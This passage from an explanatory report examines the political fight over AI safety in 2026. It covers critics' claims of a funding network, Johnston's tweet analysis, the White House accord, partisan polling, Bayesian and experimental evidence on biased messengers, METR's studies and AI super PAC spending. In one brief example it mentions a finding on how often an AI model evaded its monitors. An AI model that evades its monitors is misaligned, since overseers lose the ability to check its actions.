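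Some conservatives also fear for free speech. The Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it sees as online censorship, argues in *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) that whoever defines a "safe" AI system gains influence over what the system tells people. Its main example is Aviv Ovadya, who in 2021 suggested ways for Facebook to restrict Trump's account without banning him, and later advised OpenAI on how the public could help set rules for AI. Conservatives who resented social media moderation have some reason to worry about a repeat with AI.

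Not all the critics are on the right. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, compares the field to a drone safety programme that ignores aviation engineers and pays young graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones. Greenwood would prefer the slow, boring regulation that drones received. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, wants AI stopped and thinks effective altruism is too close to the companies to do it.

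Defenders concede part of this case. Johnston, for example, agrees that many well-funded groups are pushing their message about AI risk and that powerful interest groups deserve scepticism. Other parts are overstated. Bass says METR is on Anthropic's payroll, but a foundation that owns shares in Anthropic is not Anthropic itself. Whether the connection biases METR's work is a separate question. Wang counts a job at the Roots of Progress Institute as a link to the slowdown campaign, though the institute exists to promote technological progress. The critics also contradict one another, since Trump says regulation would ruin the AI companies and Bass says Anthropic is seeking regulatory capture.

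The network also has an innocent explanation. People who fear a danger tend to find, fund and hire one another, as environmentalists do. The July letter's organizers named the two non-profits that had helped them, and Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears are sincere. But the critics have a good point that when a think tank, an evaluator and a group of journalists share funders and friends, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three unconnected groups.

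### Who drove the backlash?

In the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston examined whether the September attacks on safety groups were earnest scepticism or an organized campaign. He used keyword searches and AI tools to collect over 10,000 tweets, identify dozens of accounts promoting the attacks, and sort their posts into nine lines of argument. Some posts called effective altruism a "doomer cult", tied AI safety to the woke left, criticized METR, or said that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine arguments had circulated before, and each spiked immediately after Coxon resigned.

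Johnston traced much of the activity to overlapping accounts with ties to the White House, the AI industry and its political groups. They included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the industry-backed Leading the Future, and the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts. Johnston concluded that the safety groups' accusers were running the kind of coordinated messaging campaign they complained about.

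Johnston, who did the analysis, has a stake in the dispute. He leads the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns on the conduct of AI companies and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. He chose accounts because they were attacking AI safety, so their frequent attacks are unsurprising. He did not run the same count on accounts that support AI safety, which probably also posted more that week. Posts would have jumped after the biggest AI story of the year with or without coordination. Some heavy posters had no known industry ties, and a few were on the left and dismissed safety fears as industry hype. The count also does not measure whether the tweets changed anyone's mind.

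Johnston and Wang studied opposite sides of the dispute, and each found connected people making similar arguments at about the same time and inferred a campaign. Both have shown that a network exists, but neither has published instructions sent from one member to another. Johnston's counts do support the claim that the arguments against AI safety groups already existed and became prominent when the public started to listen.

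### From hoax to accord

Trump was still dismissing the warnings on 21 September, according to the left-leaning Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings* (2026). By the end of the month he had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six AI companies, which agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Amodei, whom Trump had recently accused of pretending to be a "perfect little angel", attended the meeting with Musk and Huang, according to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026). Trump also ordered federal agencies to rename AI "Super Intelligence", according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026).

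The Accord creates no legally binding rules, according to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (2026). But the White House was considering whether to give it legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026), and the commitments included outside audits. Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, but he was now endorsing something close to what evaluators do. Sceptics can reasonably suspect that the companies and the White House hoped to avoid a law. Even so, the Accord made it easier for Republicans to favour audits. It did little to help the safety groups' reputation, because it was Trump's own project with the companies as partners.

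In October a new federal body, the Super Intelligence Force, held its first meeting. According to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), the force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models. It assigned Emil Michael, who a month earlier had called the ideology behind AI safety dystopian, to set up incident reporting.

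On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Mowshowitz (2026) sets them out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. They include risk assessments, audits, evaluators with access like that of employees, and a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Democrats, whom Trump accused of stoking the panic, won both houses of Congress that month and will take control in January 2027. A law of this kind would therefore need their votes and probably Trump's signature as well.

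### Has the public split?

In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Similarly, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans said the risks of AI were very serious in a poll of 18 to 21 September, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

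That 24-point gap is a little wider than the parties' gap over the cause of global warming in 2001, though the questions differ too much for more than a rough comparison. The gap between liberals and conservatives opened because liberals became more worried. They may have been reacting against Trump's enthusiasm for AI, much as Merkley and Stecula found that Republicans reacted against Democrats on climate. Another possibility is that conservatives would have become more worried too if their leaders had not played down the danger. Polls from two dates cannot show which explanation is right, and the September polls were taken too early to measure any lasting effect of Trump's posts.

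The parties are closer on what to do. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found 86% support for independent safety standards for AI companies, a share that must include many Republicans. Americans wanted AI slowed but not stopped, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

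There are early signs that AI could help Democrats as a campaign issue. Quinnipiac's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that independents sided with Democrats on AI and that 71% of those polled preferred candidates who support stricter guardrails. A party that gains votes from an issue has a reason to claim it, which would make AI safety more partisan.

For now, the sharpest division is among elites, and it only partly follows party lines. The White House and its allies in technology are on one side, while several Republicans in Congress have joined Democrats in proposing rules. The public has begun to divide over how much to fear AI, but much less over whether AI companies need outside checks. Public opinion on AI could change, since climate opinion looked similar in 2001, before the gap tripled.

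An AI safety group that wants Republicans to listen can therefore start with audits and the speed of development, which many Republicans already care about, without first asking them to believe that AI may end humanity. It would need to be open about its reasons and funders, because critics of Humans First made a scandal out of who had set it up.

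## Why a source thought to be biased can still be believed

A source with a known bias can sometimes tell an audience more than a neutral one. Critics who trace an AI warning to a network of funders and friends say that people in the network would have given the warning whatever the facts were, so the public learns nothing from it. That conclusion follows if the premise is true, but few sources are that predictable.

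### What a warning is worth

A message is evidence for a claim only if the source is likelier to send it when the claim is true than when it is false. A smoke alarm that never stops ringing gives no information, even on the day of a fire. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(message if true) / P(message if false)

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The fraction at the end, called the likelihood ratio, is how often the source would send the message if the claim were true divided by how often it would send it if the claim were false.

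Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new AI model is dangerous, and then a campaign group warns about it. The listener believes the group would warn about 90% of dangerous models but also about 60% of safe ones. A warning is then only 1.5 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so the listener's estimate rises to about 27%. Now suppose the warning comes from a trade association of AI developers instead. The listener expects the association to deny danger, and thinks it would warn about only half of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. Its warning is 10 times as likely if the model is dangerous, so the listener's estimate rises to about 71%.

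| Source | Warns if dangerous | Warns if safe | Estimate after a warning | Estimate after no warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Trade association | 50% | 5% | 71% | 12% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any biased source. A warning from the campaign group barely changes the listener's view. If the group examines a model and decides not to warn, the listener's view changes a lot, because people don't expect the group to reassure them.

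The trade association rarely raises a false alarm, but it misses half of the dangerous models, while the campaign group misses one in ten. The association is therefore not the better judge of danger, and someone who listened only to it would often get no warning when they needed one.

The percentages are also the listener's own beliefs about the source, so they may differ between listeners. Someone who thinks the campaign group warns about only 10% of safe models would go from 20% to 69% on hearing the same warning. Both listeners have reasoned correctly, and they end up 42 points apart. Repeating the warning will not bring them closer to agreement, but a public list of models that the group examined and passed might, because they disagree about how often the group raises false alarms.

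The formula also quantifies the critics' point about groups that share funders and friends. If another group with the same habits examines the model independently and also warns, the sceptical listener's estimate rises from 27% to 36%, but if that group is only repeating what its friends told it, the estimate should stay at 27%.

### Advisers with a known bias

In 1985 the political scientist Randall Calvert argued that a biased adviser can be more useful than a neutral one, contrary to the conventional view. When a leader who leans towards a policy consults someone who nearly always favours such policies, a yes is expected and the leader carries on, but a no changes the decision. A no from a neutral adviser is weaker evidence against the policy, because neutral advisers also reject borderline cases. *When biased advice is a good thing* (Myers, 1998) applied the argument to foreign policy,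 where an unexpected objection from a biased adviser can warn a leader of a disaster.

Calvert concluded that a rational person may prefer advisers who share their leanings. By that reasoning, a Republican senator who takes advice on AI mainly from conservatives isn't necessarily closed-minded, because a warning from one of them could change the senator's vote. But Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, model a leader choosing between a loyal adviser and a better-informed but more biased one, and find that the leader drops the informed adviser if the bias grows large enough.

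Advisers know that listeners judge them in this way, and they may change what they say. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes a social scientist who is not racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker will take the advice seriously but will also think it more likely that she is racist, and will discount her advice on everything else. If she expects to advise on many other questions, she may recommend affirmative action against her own judgement, only so that people will listen to her later. The policy maker can work this out, and so learns nothing from her recommendation even when she means it.

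In Morris's model, the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the adviser gets an imperfect signal of which it is. A "good" adviser wants what the decision maker wants, while a "bad" one always pushes towards 1. Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time and the decision maker thinks the adviser is as likely to be good as bad. If the adviser has no future influence to protect, a message of 1 raises the decision maker's belief in 1 from 50% to only 63%, because a bad adviser would send it whatever the signal. A message of 0 lowers that belief to 10%, because only a good adviser would send it.

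When the adviser does expect to give advice again, sending a 1 damages her reputation even if it turns out to be correct, because bad advisers send 1 more often. If she cares enough about the future, she will not send an honest 1, and neither message will carry any information. But Morris finds that concern for reputation can help or harm overall, because it also restrains bad advisers and helps listeners find out who is good.

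An evaluator that wants conservatives to keep reading its reports is in the position of Morris's social scientist. An alarming result will hurt its standing with readers who suspect it of alarmism, even if events later prove it right. If it softens the result and readers find out, they will have no reason to believe its reassuring reports either, so it can't gain credibility by aiming for a certain number of comforting findings. The 6% in the table depends on the listener believing that the group would have warned if it had found a problem. Unlike Morris's social scientist, who can only talk, an evaluator can show its data and promise in advance to publish whatever it finds, which makes it harder to shade a result.

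### Experiments on statements against type

A statement against type is the opposite of what the audience expects the speaker to say, given the speaker's interests or loyalties. Many of the experiments on such statements have involved American Republicans.

Benegal and Scruggs (2018), in *Correcting misinformation about climate change*, had people read a short article in which a Republican politician disputed the scientific consensus. Some also read a correction attributed to climate scientists, Democratic politicians or Republican politicians. Their post in The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, describes a pilot with 970 people and a main study with 1,338, both recruited online. The scientists' correction had a moderate effect, and the Democratic correction had little. The Republican correction worked best on Republicans and independents, and raised agreement that climate change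 is serious by up to 15% more than the scientists' correction did.

Republicans who read a Republican's correction heard something unexpected from their own side, so their answers can't show whether the surprise or the shared party persuaded them. But Democrats also agreed more with the science after a Republican corrected the article than after a Democrat did, and loyalty to their own party cannot explain that. The researchers' explanation, reported in UConn Today's *Republicans More Persuasive than Scientists on Climate Change*, is that such statements are surprising and potentially risky for a Republican to make.

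In *Rumors and Health Care Reform* (2015), Adam Berinsky found the same pattern with the rumour that Barack Obama's health care law would set up "death panels" to decide whether elderly people deserved treatment. In May 2010, he gave nearly 1,600 Americans invented news stories about the law. Some stories contained only the rumour. Others added a rebuttal from two non-partisan bodies, the American Medical Association and the AARP, which represents older people. Two versions also quoted a politician, one a Republican senator and the other a Democratic congressman.

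Of those who read no story, 50% rejected the rumour, compared with 58% of those who read the Republican's quotation. The three corrections did not differ reliably in the full sample. Among the 876 people who passed attention checks, the Republican correction worked best among both Democrats and Republicans, though its lead over the non-partisan correction was only marginally significant. A week later, the corrections had lost much of their effect and the differences between the groups were no longer significant. Berinsky also found signs that repeating a rumour to refute it can strengthen it.

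Not every test has worked. In *The limited effects of partisan and consensus messaging in correcting science misperceptions*, Chockalingam, Wu and colleagues (2021) reported limited effects from both kinds of message. They also argued that earlier climate studies often failed to isolate the effect of telling people about a consensus.

The Covid-19 vaccines let researchers study what people did as well as what they said in surveys. Donald Trump had supported the vaccines but said little about them after leaving office, and many of his supporters refused them. For *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues*, Larsen, Ryan and colleagues (2023) cut his remarks on Fox News into a 27-second advert. In October 2021 they spent just under $100,000 showing it on YouTube in randomly chosen counties with low vaccination rates. The advert led to about 103 extra vaccinations per county on average,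 or roughly 104,000 across the 1,014 counties where it was shown, at about a dollar each.

The estimate is uncertain. The one-tailed p-value was 0.097, so the result misses the usual standard of significance even on a test that looks only for an increase. The true figure could be as low as two vaccinations per county, and the vaccination rate results lose significance when larger counties are given more weight. The advert also seemed to work better in counties where Trump's support was weaker.

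Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025) ran ten experiments with 85,191 Americans between 2020 and 2022 for *Endorsements vs. information*, and the results left them wary of political endorsements. In October 2020, Trump's endorsement of a vaccine made people in one party more likely to want it and people in the other less likely. By April 2021, endorsements from Obama and Joe Biden made unvaccinated people in both parties less willing to get vaccinated. Facts about how well the vaccines worked sometimes had no effect, but when they had one, it was similar for Republicans and Democrats.

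These findings are more consistent than they seem. Trump's endorsement in October 2020 was unsurprising because his government was paying to develop the vaccines. Endorsements from Obama and Biden were unsurprising too. Without surprise, a famous politician's endorsement is only a party cue. Still, even the best results are far smaller than the jump to 71% in the worked example. Berinsky expected this, because participants already knew about the controversy and many did not read closely.

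### When the audience changes its mind about the speaker

All of this assumes that the audience still sees the speaker as one of its own, or at least as having the same loyalties as before. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina, found that an audience may stop seeing a speaker that way. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *GOP group aims to educate fellow Republicans on climate change*, all Inglis once knew about climate change was that Al Gore wanted action on it, and that was enough for him to oppose it. Trips to Antarctica and the Great Barrier Reef with the House Science Committee helped change his mind. In 2010, after he told a radio host that humans were contributing to climate change, he lost his party's nomination to Trey Gowdy by 71% to 29%.

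Inglis called his statement on climate his "most enduring heresy" (Breslow 2012, *Bob Inglis*). In a departing interview excerpted by SEJ, a society of environmental journalists, he said voters thought he had gone over to "Satan's side". Conservative organizations had always rated him well, according to Fox News, yet his challengers portrayed him as a liberal.

They had other things against him besides climate. He had voted for the 2008 bank bailout, opposed the troop surge in Iraq and told activists to turn off the broadcaster Glenn Beck. The American Spectator's *Good-Bye, ‘Bailout Bob’ Inglis* blamed the bailout for his loss, and pointed out that another South Carolina Republican who had voted for it, Gresham Barrett, lost his race for governor on the same day. Inglis also blamed his refusal to endorse conspiracy theories about Obama, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Rep.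 Bob Inglis R of South Carolina*. He says climate mattered most, but nobody can check that. Whatever the main cause, a man with a solidly conservative record ended up outside the group whose trust he needed.

This happens even with a fair-minded audience. Suppose a listener is 95% sure that an official of the trade association leans towards denying danger, but sees a 5% chance that the official privately agrees with the campaign group. Suppose also that the listener never finds out whether the official's warnings were right. When the official warns that a model is dangerous, the listener's estimate of danger rises from 20% to 63%, and the suspicion that the official is really a campaigner rises from 5% to 20%. A second warning, about an unrelated model, brings the estimate for that model to only 48%. A third warning, about another unrelated model, brings the estimate to only 34%, and by then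 the listener is about 85% sure the official is a campaigner. Each statement against type weakens the reputation that makes such statements persuasive. Organizations can lose their reputation in the same way, for example when a scientific journal endorses a presidential candidate.

Voters who reject someone as their representative may still believe him on a single subject. Inglis remained a useful messenger after losing an election, and helped develop climate adverts aimed at Republicans. Matthew Goldberg and colleagues ran a month of adverts for sceptical Republicans in selected districts and surveyed 1,600 residents before and after. Republicans' understanding of the dangers of climate change rose by several percentage points, according to *Tailored messaging increases understanding of climate change* (2021).

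The argument over Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was also about who the speaker really was. People expect an AI company's researcher to defend the company, so his warning was unexpected. But if Goertzel is right that Coxon had long believed in AI catastrophe, it was the kind of warning the public already expected from AI safety advocates, and it deserves the smaller ratio. Either way, whether the companies are taking such risks depends on other evidence. Campaigners who recruit an insider or a conservative to speak for them should expect opponents to look for an earlier connection to the cause, and would do better to disclose it themselves.

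### METR and the slower programmers

Critics suspect the evaluator METR of exaggerating what AI can do, but in July 2025 it published a result that pointed the other way. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 programmers working on large software projects, with which they had five years' experience on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, were randomly allowed or forbidden to use AI tools on each, and recorded how long each took.

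The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed the reduction had been 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. They warned that the setting was unusual, and that the result did not show AI to be useless elsewhere or rule out faster work with later models.

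METR began a larger study in August 2025, but its results were harder to interpret. For ten of the original programmers, tasks took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For 47 new recruits, the reduction was 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR (2026) called this very weak evidence of how much AI now helps, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, which are probably the tasks where AI helps most. METR therefore thought the true gain was likely larger than it had measured.

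In the spring of 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, who typically said that AI made them three times as fast and their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable (METR, 2026). METR gave reasons to doubt these figures, including its 2025 study, in which programmers had misjudged AI's effect on their speed by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

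Someone who thinks METR exaggerates AI's abilities should count the 2025 study in its favour, since an organization bent on exaggeration would have been unlikely to run it and even less likely to publish it. But whether a statement goes against a source's expected bias depends on what bias the audience expects. To someone who thinks METR is hostile to AI, a study showing that AI tools waste programmers' time is what they would expect from METR. A suspicious reader could also say that METR returned to the expected story in its later papers, where it argued that the real gains were bigger than its data showed. However, METR published the weak numbers and explained at length why nobody should rely on them. Nobody has measured whether any of this changed what METR's critics think of it, and they still attacked it in September 2026.

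Before the results of the 2025 study were known, Becker and colleagues asked outside experts to predict them. Economists forecast that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and machine learning researchers forecast 38%. Because of these forecasts, readers don't have to take METR's word that the finding was surprising. Other evaluators could easily copy this method by asking their critics to predict the results before testing a model. A critic who had predicted in writing what a biased evaluator would find would have a harder time dismissing a different result.

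## What endorsements, advocacy and campaign spending do to trust

METR can publish results that surprise its critics, but most AI safety groups also try to change what governments do, and critics often judge a group's research by its politics. People use the word "political" for at least five acts, each of which affects trust differently. A group can state a finding, such as how often a model evaded its monitors. It can recommend a policy, such as mandatory audits. It can campaign for a bill with lobbyists, rallies or adverts. It can endorse a candidate, or pay for adverts that help one. Or it can take a stand on an unrelated cause, such as abortion or immigration.

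### Findings and recommendations

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University gave more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dave Wilson, and one of six versions of a Facebook post by him. The versions ranged from a plain statement of a finding to a call for a specific policy, as a member of the team explained in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*. Five of the six did not harm Wilson's credibility or that of his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*.

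The exception was the version in which Wilson called for more nuclear power plants. He lost no credibility by calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants, which is just as specific a policy, so readers seem to have objected more to nuclear power than to a scientist having opinions. But each version had only about 200 readers, so the experiment could have missed small effects. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reported that the climate scientist Simon Donner welcomed the findings but warned that they were no "green light" to say anything without thinking of the consequences.

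Stating a finding can also reduce credibility. In *Politicized Scientists* (Alabrese, Capozza and Garg, 2024), Americans rated fictional economists who shared research on Twitter. Republicans found an economist less credible for sharing research that suited Democrats, and less credible still if the economist also showed left-wing sympathies. Democrats found economists more credible for sharing research that suited Democrats. An evaluator that publishes anything that matters to a political fight cannot avoid this loss of credibility, which is a reason to be careful about losses it can avoid.

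### Campaigning

Experiments on lobbying for a particular bill are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from the March for Science, a set of rallies across the United States in April 2017. *The Polarizing Effect of the March for Science on Attitudes toward Scientists* (Motta, 2018) surveyed the same people three days before the march and two days after it. Liberals' opinions of scientists improved and conservatives' worsened, but opinions of scientific research hardly changed.

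Motta could not randomly assign who heard about the march, so other news that week may explain part of the change. The marchers were also defending science in general rather than asking for a law. Still, conservatives could dislike what the scientists did and think no less of their research. For an evaluator, what people think of its research matters more than whether they like its actions.

### Endorsing a candidate

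In October 2020 the scientific journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, tested how learning of the endorsement affected people. Zhang filed the design and planned analysis in advance and recruited 4,260 American adults online in the summer of 2021. Half of them read a summary of the endorsement with a screenshot of the article. The other half, the control group, read that *Nature* had redesigned its website and print edition. The main analysis covered the 3,885 people who preferred either Biden or Trump.

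Trump supporters who read about the endorsement rated *Nature* 0.85 standard deviations lower on whether it gives well-informed advice and 0.63 lower on whether it is unbiased. Social scientists usually call a difference of 0.8 large. Biden supporters' ratings barely rose. The gap between the two groups over whether *Nature* is well informed grew to about 3.5 times its original size.

Zhang then offered all participants articles on how well vaccines worked against new Covid variants, as Delta was spreading. They could choose from *Nature*, the Mayo Clinic or news websites, or decline. Among Trump supporters, 23% of those who had read about the endorsement asked for the *Nature* article, compared with 37% of the control group. The endorsement did not noticeably change what either side thought of the candidates. *Nature*'s editors later defended the endorsement, arguing that some occasions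 demand one, and an editor who believes that may accept the loss of trust.

Belief in a specific claim held up better than trust in the journal. Zhang showed participants a statement, attributed to *Nature*, that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are changing the climate. Reading about the endorsement did not significantly change whether Trump supporters believed it. Most had probably made up their minds about climate years earlier, so the result is weak evidence that a distrusted source can still persuade. The drop in requests for the vaccine article may be the more serious harm, because people can't be persuaded by something they don't read.

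Trump supporters who had thought *Nature* very unlikely to have made an endorsement lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure it had. If that holds for other organizations, a group seen as neutral would lose the most trust by making an endorsement, and a group that everybody already considers partisan would lose little.

The endorsement also lowered Trump supporters' trust in American scientists generally, by 0.13 standard deviations on how well informed they seemed and 0.16 on how unbiased. Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin (2024), in *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"*, re-analysed the data for the Institute for Replication, a network that checks published research. They reproduced Zhang's results with only trivial exceptions, then tried other methods, including one that used participants' answers about which candidate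 *Nature* had endorsed. The harm to *Nature* held up, but they found weaker evidence of harm to scientists in general. Because they used Zhang's participants, they couldn't test whether a new sample would respond the same way.

An endorsement may even put off people who support the same candidate. In *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*, Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023) invented a group called Get Outdoors: Park Rangers of America. Some participants read that it had endorsed Biden, some that it had endorsed Trump, and some that it simply helped people enjoy national parks. Participants then voted to give a $100 donation to Get Outdoors, a firefighters' group or a dentists' group.

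| Share voting to give the money to Get Outdoors | No endorsement | Endorsed Biden | Endorsed Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden supporters | 63.5% | 52.3% | 12.6% |
| Trump supporters | 72.5% | 33.3% | 54.1% |

Biden supporters did not lose trust in *Nature* in the same way. One possible reason is that *Nature* was criticizing Trump's handling of a pandemic, a subject on which a scientific journal has some expertise, whereas park rangers have no particular expertise in politics. Another is that participants knew almost nothing else about Get Outdoors. A new AI evaluator is closer to Get Outdoors in this respect, because most people would first hear of it through whatever made the news.

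### A stand on an unrelated cause

Alabrese and colleagues found that 44% of about 98,000 American academics on Twitter had posted a political opinion on abortion, climate, immigration, income redistribution or racial equality between 2016 and 2022, compared with 7% of other American users. The researchers then asked 1,700 Americans to rate the credibility of fictional academics whose posts were based on real ones. Participants rated strongly Democratic academics 11% less credible than neutral ones, and strongly Republican academics 39% less credible. The drop was 7% for moderately Democratic academics and 9% for moderately Republican ones. A second sample of 2,000 people showed the same pattern.

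The penalty depended on the rater's party. Democrats rated neutral and Democratic-leaning academics about equally and Republican-leaning ones lower, while Republicans generally preferred moderate Republicans. Posting about politics therefore carries little risk for an academic whose readers all vote the same way, but a large one for an academic who needs the trust of both sides. The 128 scientists that Alabrese and colleagues surveyed expected an even larger penalty than the experiment had found.

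In *The role of universities in society*, Belot, Cassar and Ströhlein (2025) asked 2,089 Americans to divide $30 between two unnamed universities after seeing how they ranked on four measures. The university with the better academic ranking got about $3 more. Liberals gave $2.20 more to the university that ranked higher on diversity, equity and inclusion. Conservatives gave it $2.90 less, which nearly offsets the gain from a better academic ranking. But conservatives gave slightly more to universities that ranked higher on environmental sustainability. Taking up a cause outside an organization's main work does not always alienate people, even if many of them associate that cause with the other party.

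Respondents in the same study thought universities should stay out of political engagement, and many universities have promised to. ACTA, an organization of trustees and alumni that campaigns for neutrality policies, reports in *Adopt a Policy of Institutional Neutrality* that Middle Tennessee State University's March 2026 policy advises against statements in the university's name unless an issue bears directly on its core mission. Supporters of such policies argue that an official position discourages staff and students from dissenting, but I-CONnect's *Political Neutrality in Education* argues that this depends on other conditions.

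The American Association of University Professors objects that "institutional neutrality" has no single meaning. According to its *On Institutional Neutrality* (2025), the term can refer to silence on political matters, a ban on statements by academic departments, or a refusal to sell controversial investments. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, considers neutrality impossible and prefers "institutional restraint", a strong presumption against taking sides in outside controversies (*The University Problem*).

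Whether these policies win back trust is unclear. Confidence in American higher education rose six points to 42% in 2025, and Republicans' confidence rose from 20% to 26%, according to Heterodox Academy's *Public perception of US higher ed* (2025). Respondents who lacked confidence most often blamed politicization. But much else changed that year, and few people polled are likely to have read a university's policy on official statements.

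Clark and colleagues tested a promise of this kind by telling participants that real organizations, including the World Health Organization, would take steps to keep their members' political values out of their work. The message mostly failed to make the organizations look less political. An evaluator can adopt a neutrality policy to avoid new damage, but announcing one is unlikely to earn it much credit.

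### Why the studies measure trust a few minutes later

Most of these results come from questionnaires that people answered within minutes of reading something. Researchers use this method because they can randomly assign who reads about an endorsement but not which journals endorse candidates, and because following thousands of people for months costs far more than a single survey. The method is good at showing that the message caused the change, but it can't show how long the change lasts. Zhang says it is still unclear whether the effects on *Nature* were short-lived.

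People can also tell a pollster that they distrust someone without giving anything up. A Trump supporter who has just read that *Nature* backed Biden may rate the journal low out of annoyance and accept its findings the next week. Zhang's vaccine articles and Clark's donations are better measures because participants had to make a choice, but they made it in the same sitting, whereas Motta's respondents had two days to cool down after the march.

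These studies could overstate or understate the harm. People may forget a single endorsement within a week, as participants largely forgot the corrections in Berinsky's experiment on the "death panel" rumour. But opponents can bring up an endorsement for years, and one-off surveys don't measure the effect of hearing about it repeatedly from a favourite commentator.

### AI money in the 2026 midterms

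AI became a major subject of campaign spending in 2026. Most of the disclosed money came from super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. AI-focused super PACs had reported spending $72.3 million by 6 November, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). The industry's side spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that wanted more regulation spent $44.4 million.

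| Network | Main backers | What it wanted | General election results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman | Light regulation and one federal law in place of state laws | Lost all three competitive races it chose |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40 million to its non-profit arm | Binding rules for the leading AI companies | Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost |
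| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | Tech workers, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | To make the AI industry's money a liability for candidates | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

The disclosed figures probably understate the industry's side. Leading the Future and its affiliates said they had raised more than $140 million by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). The Intercept found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, a practice that a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026). Meta had put $65 million into two committees that lay dormant, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned tracker of campaign filings.

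Leading the Future and Public First spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had written an AI regulation bill. Bores lost the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat to Micah Lasher.

Win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, because a super PAC can improve its record by spending small sums on races that its candidates were going to win anyway. At one point in the primaries, 25 of the 28 candidates whom Leading the Future had backed had won and one had lost, according to *What AI companies want*, an article on Representative Ted Lieu's website. The cryptocurrency industry's Fairshake network claimed a success rate of about 92% for the whole cycle. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, calculated that Fairshake had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite,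 but only 10 of 18 competitive ones.

The success of the pro-regulation groups should be discounted in the same way, because Democrats gained more than 40 House seats and nine of the ten candidates whom the two populist groups opposed were Republicans. Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from the Democratic wave. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), reports a poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, but more cited other issues, including corruption and the cost of living.

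Both sides tried to look bipartisan. Public First and Leading the Future each had one committee for Democrats and another for Republicans. But by late October, AI sceptics as a group had spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats, according to calculations from federal filings in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026). A Republican voter who saw only the adverts could reasonably conclude that AI safety was a Democratic cause. The election figures don't measure whether that voter now trusts AI safety groups less.

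### Does partisan support hurt a popular cause?

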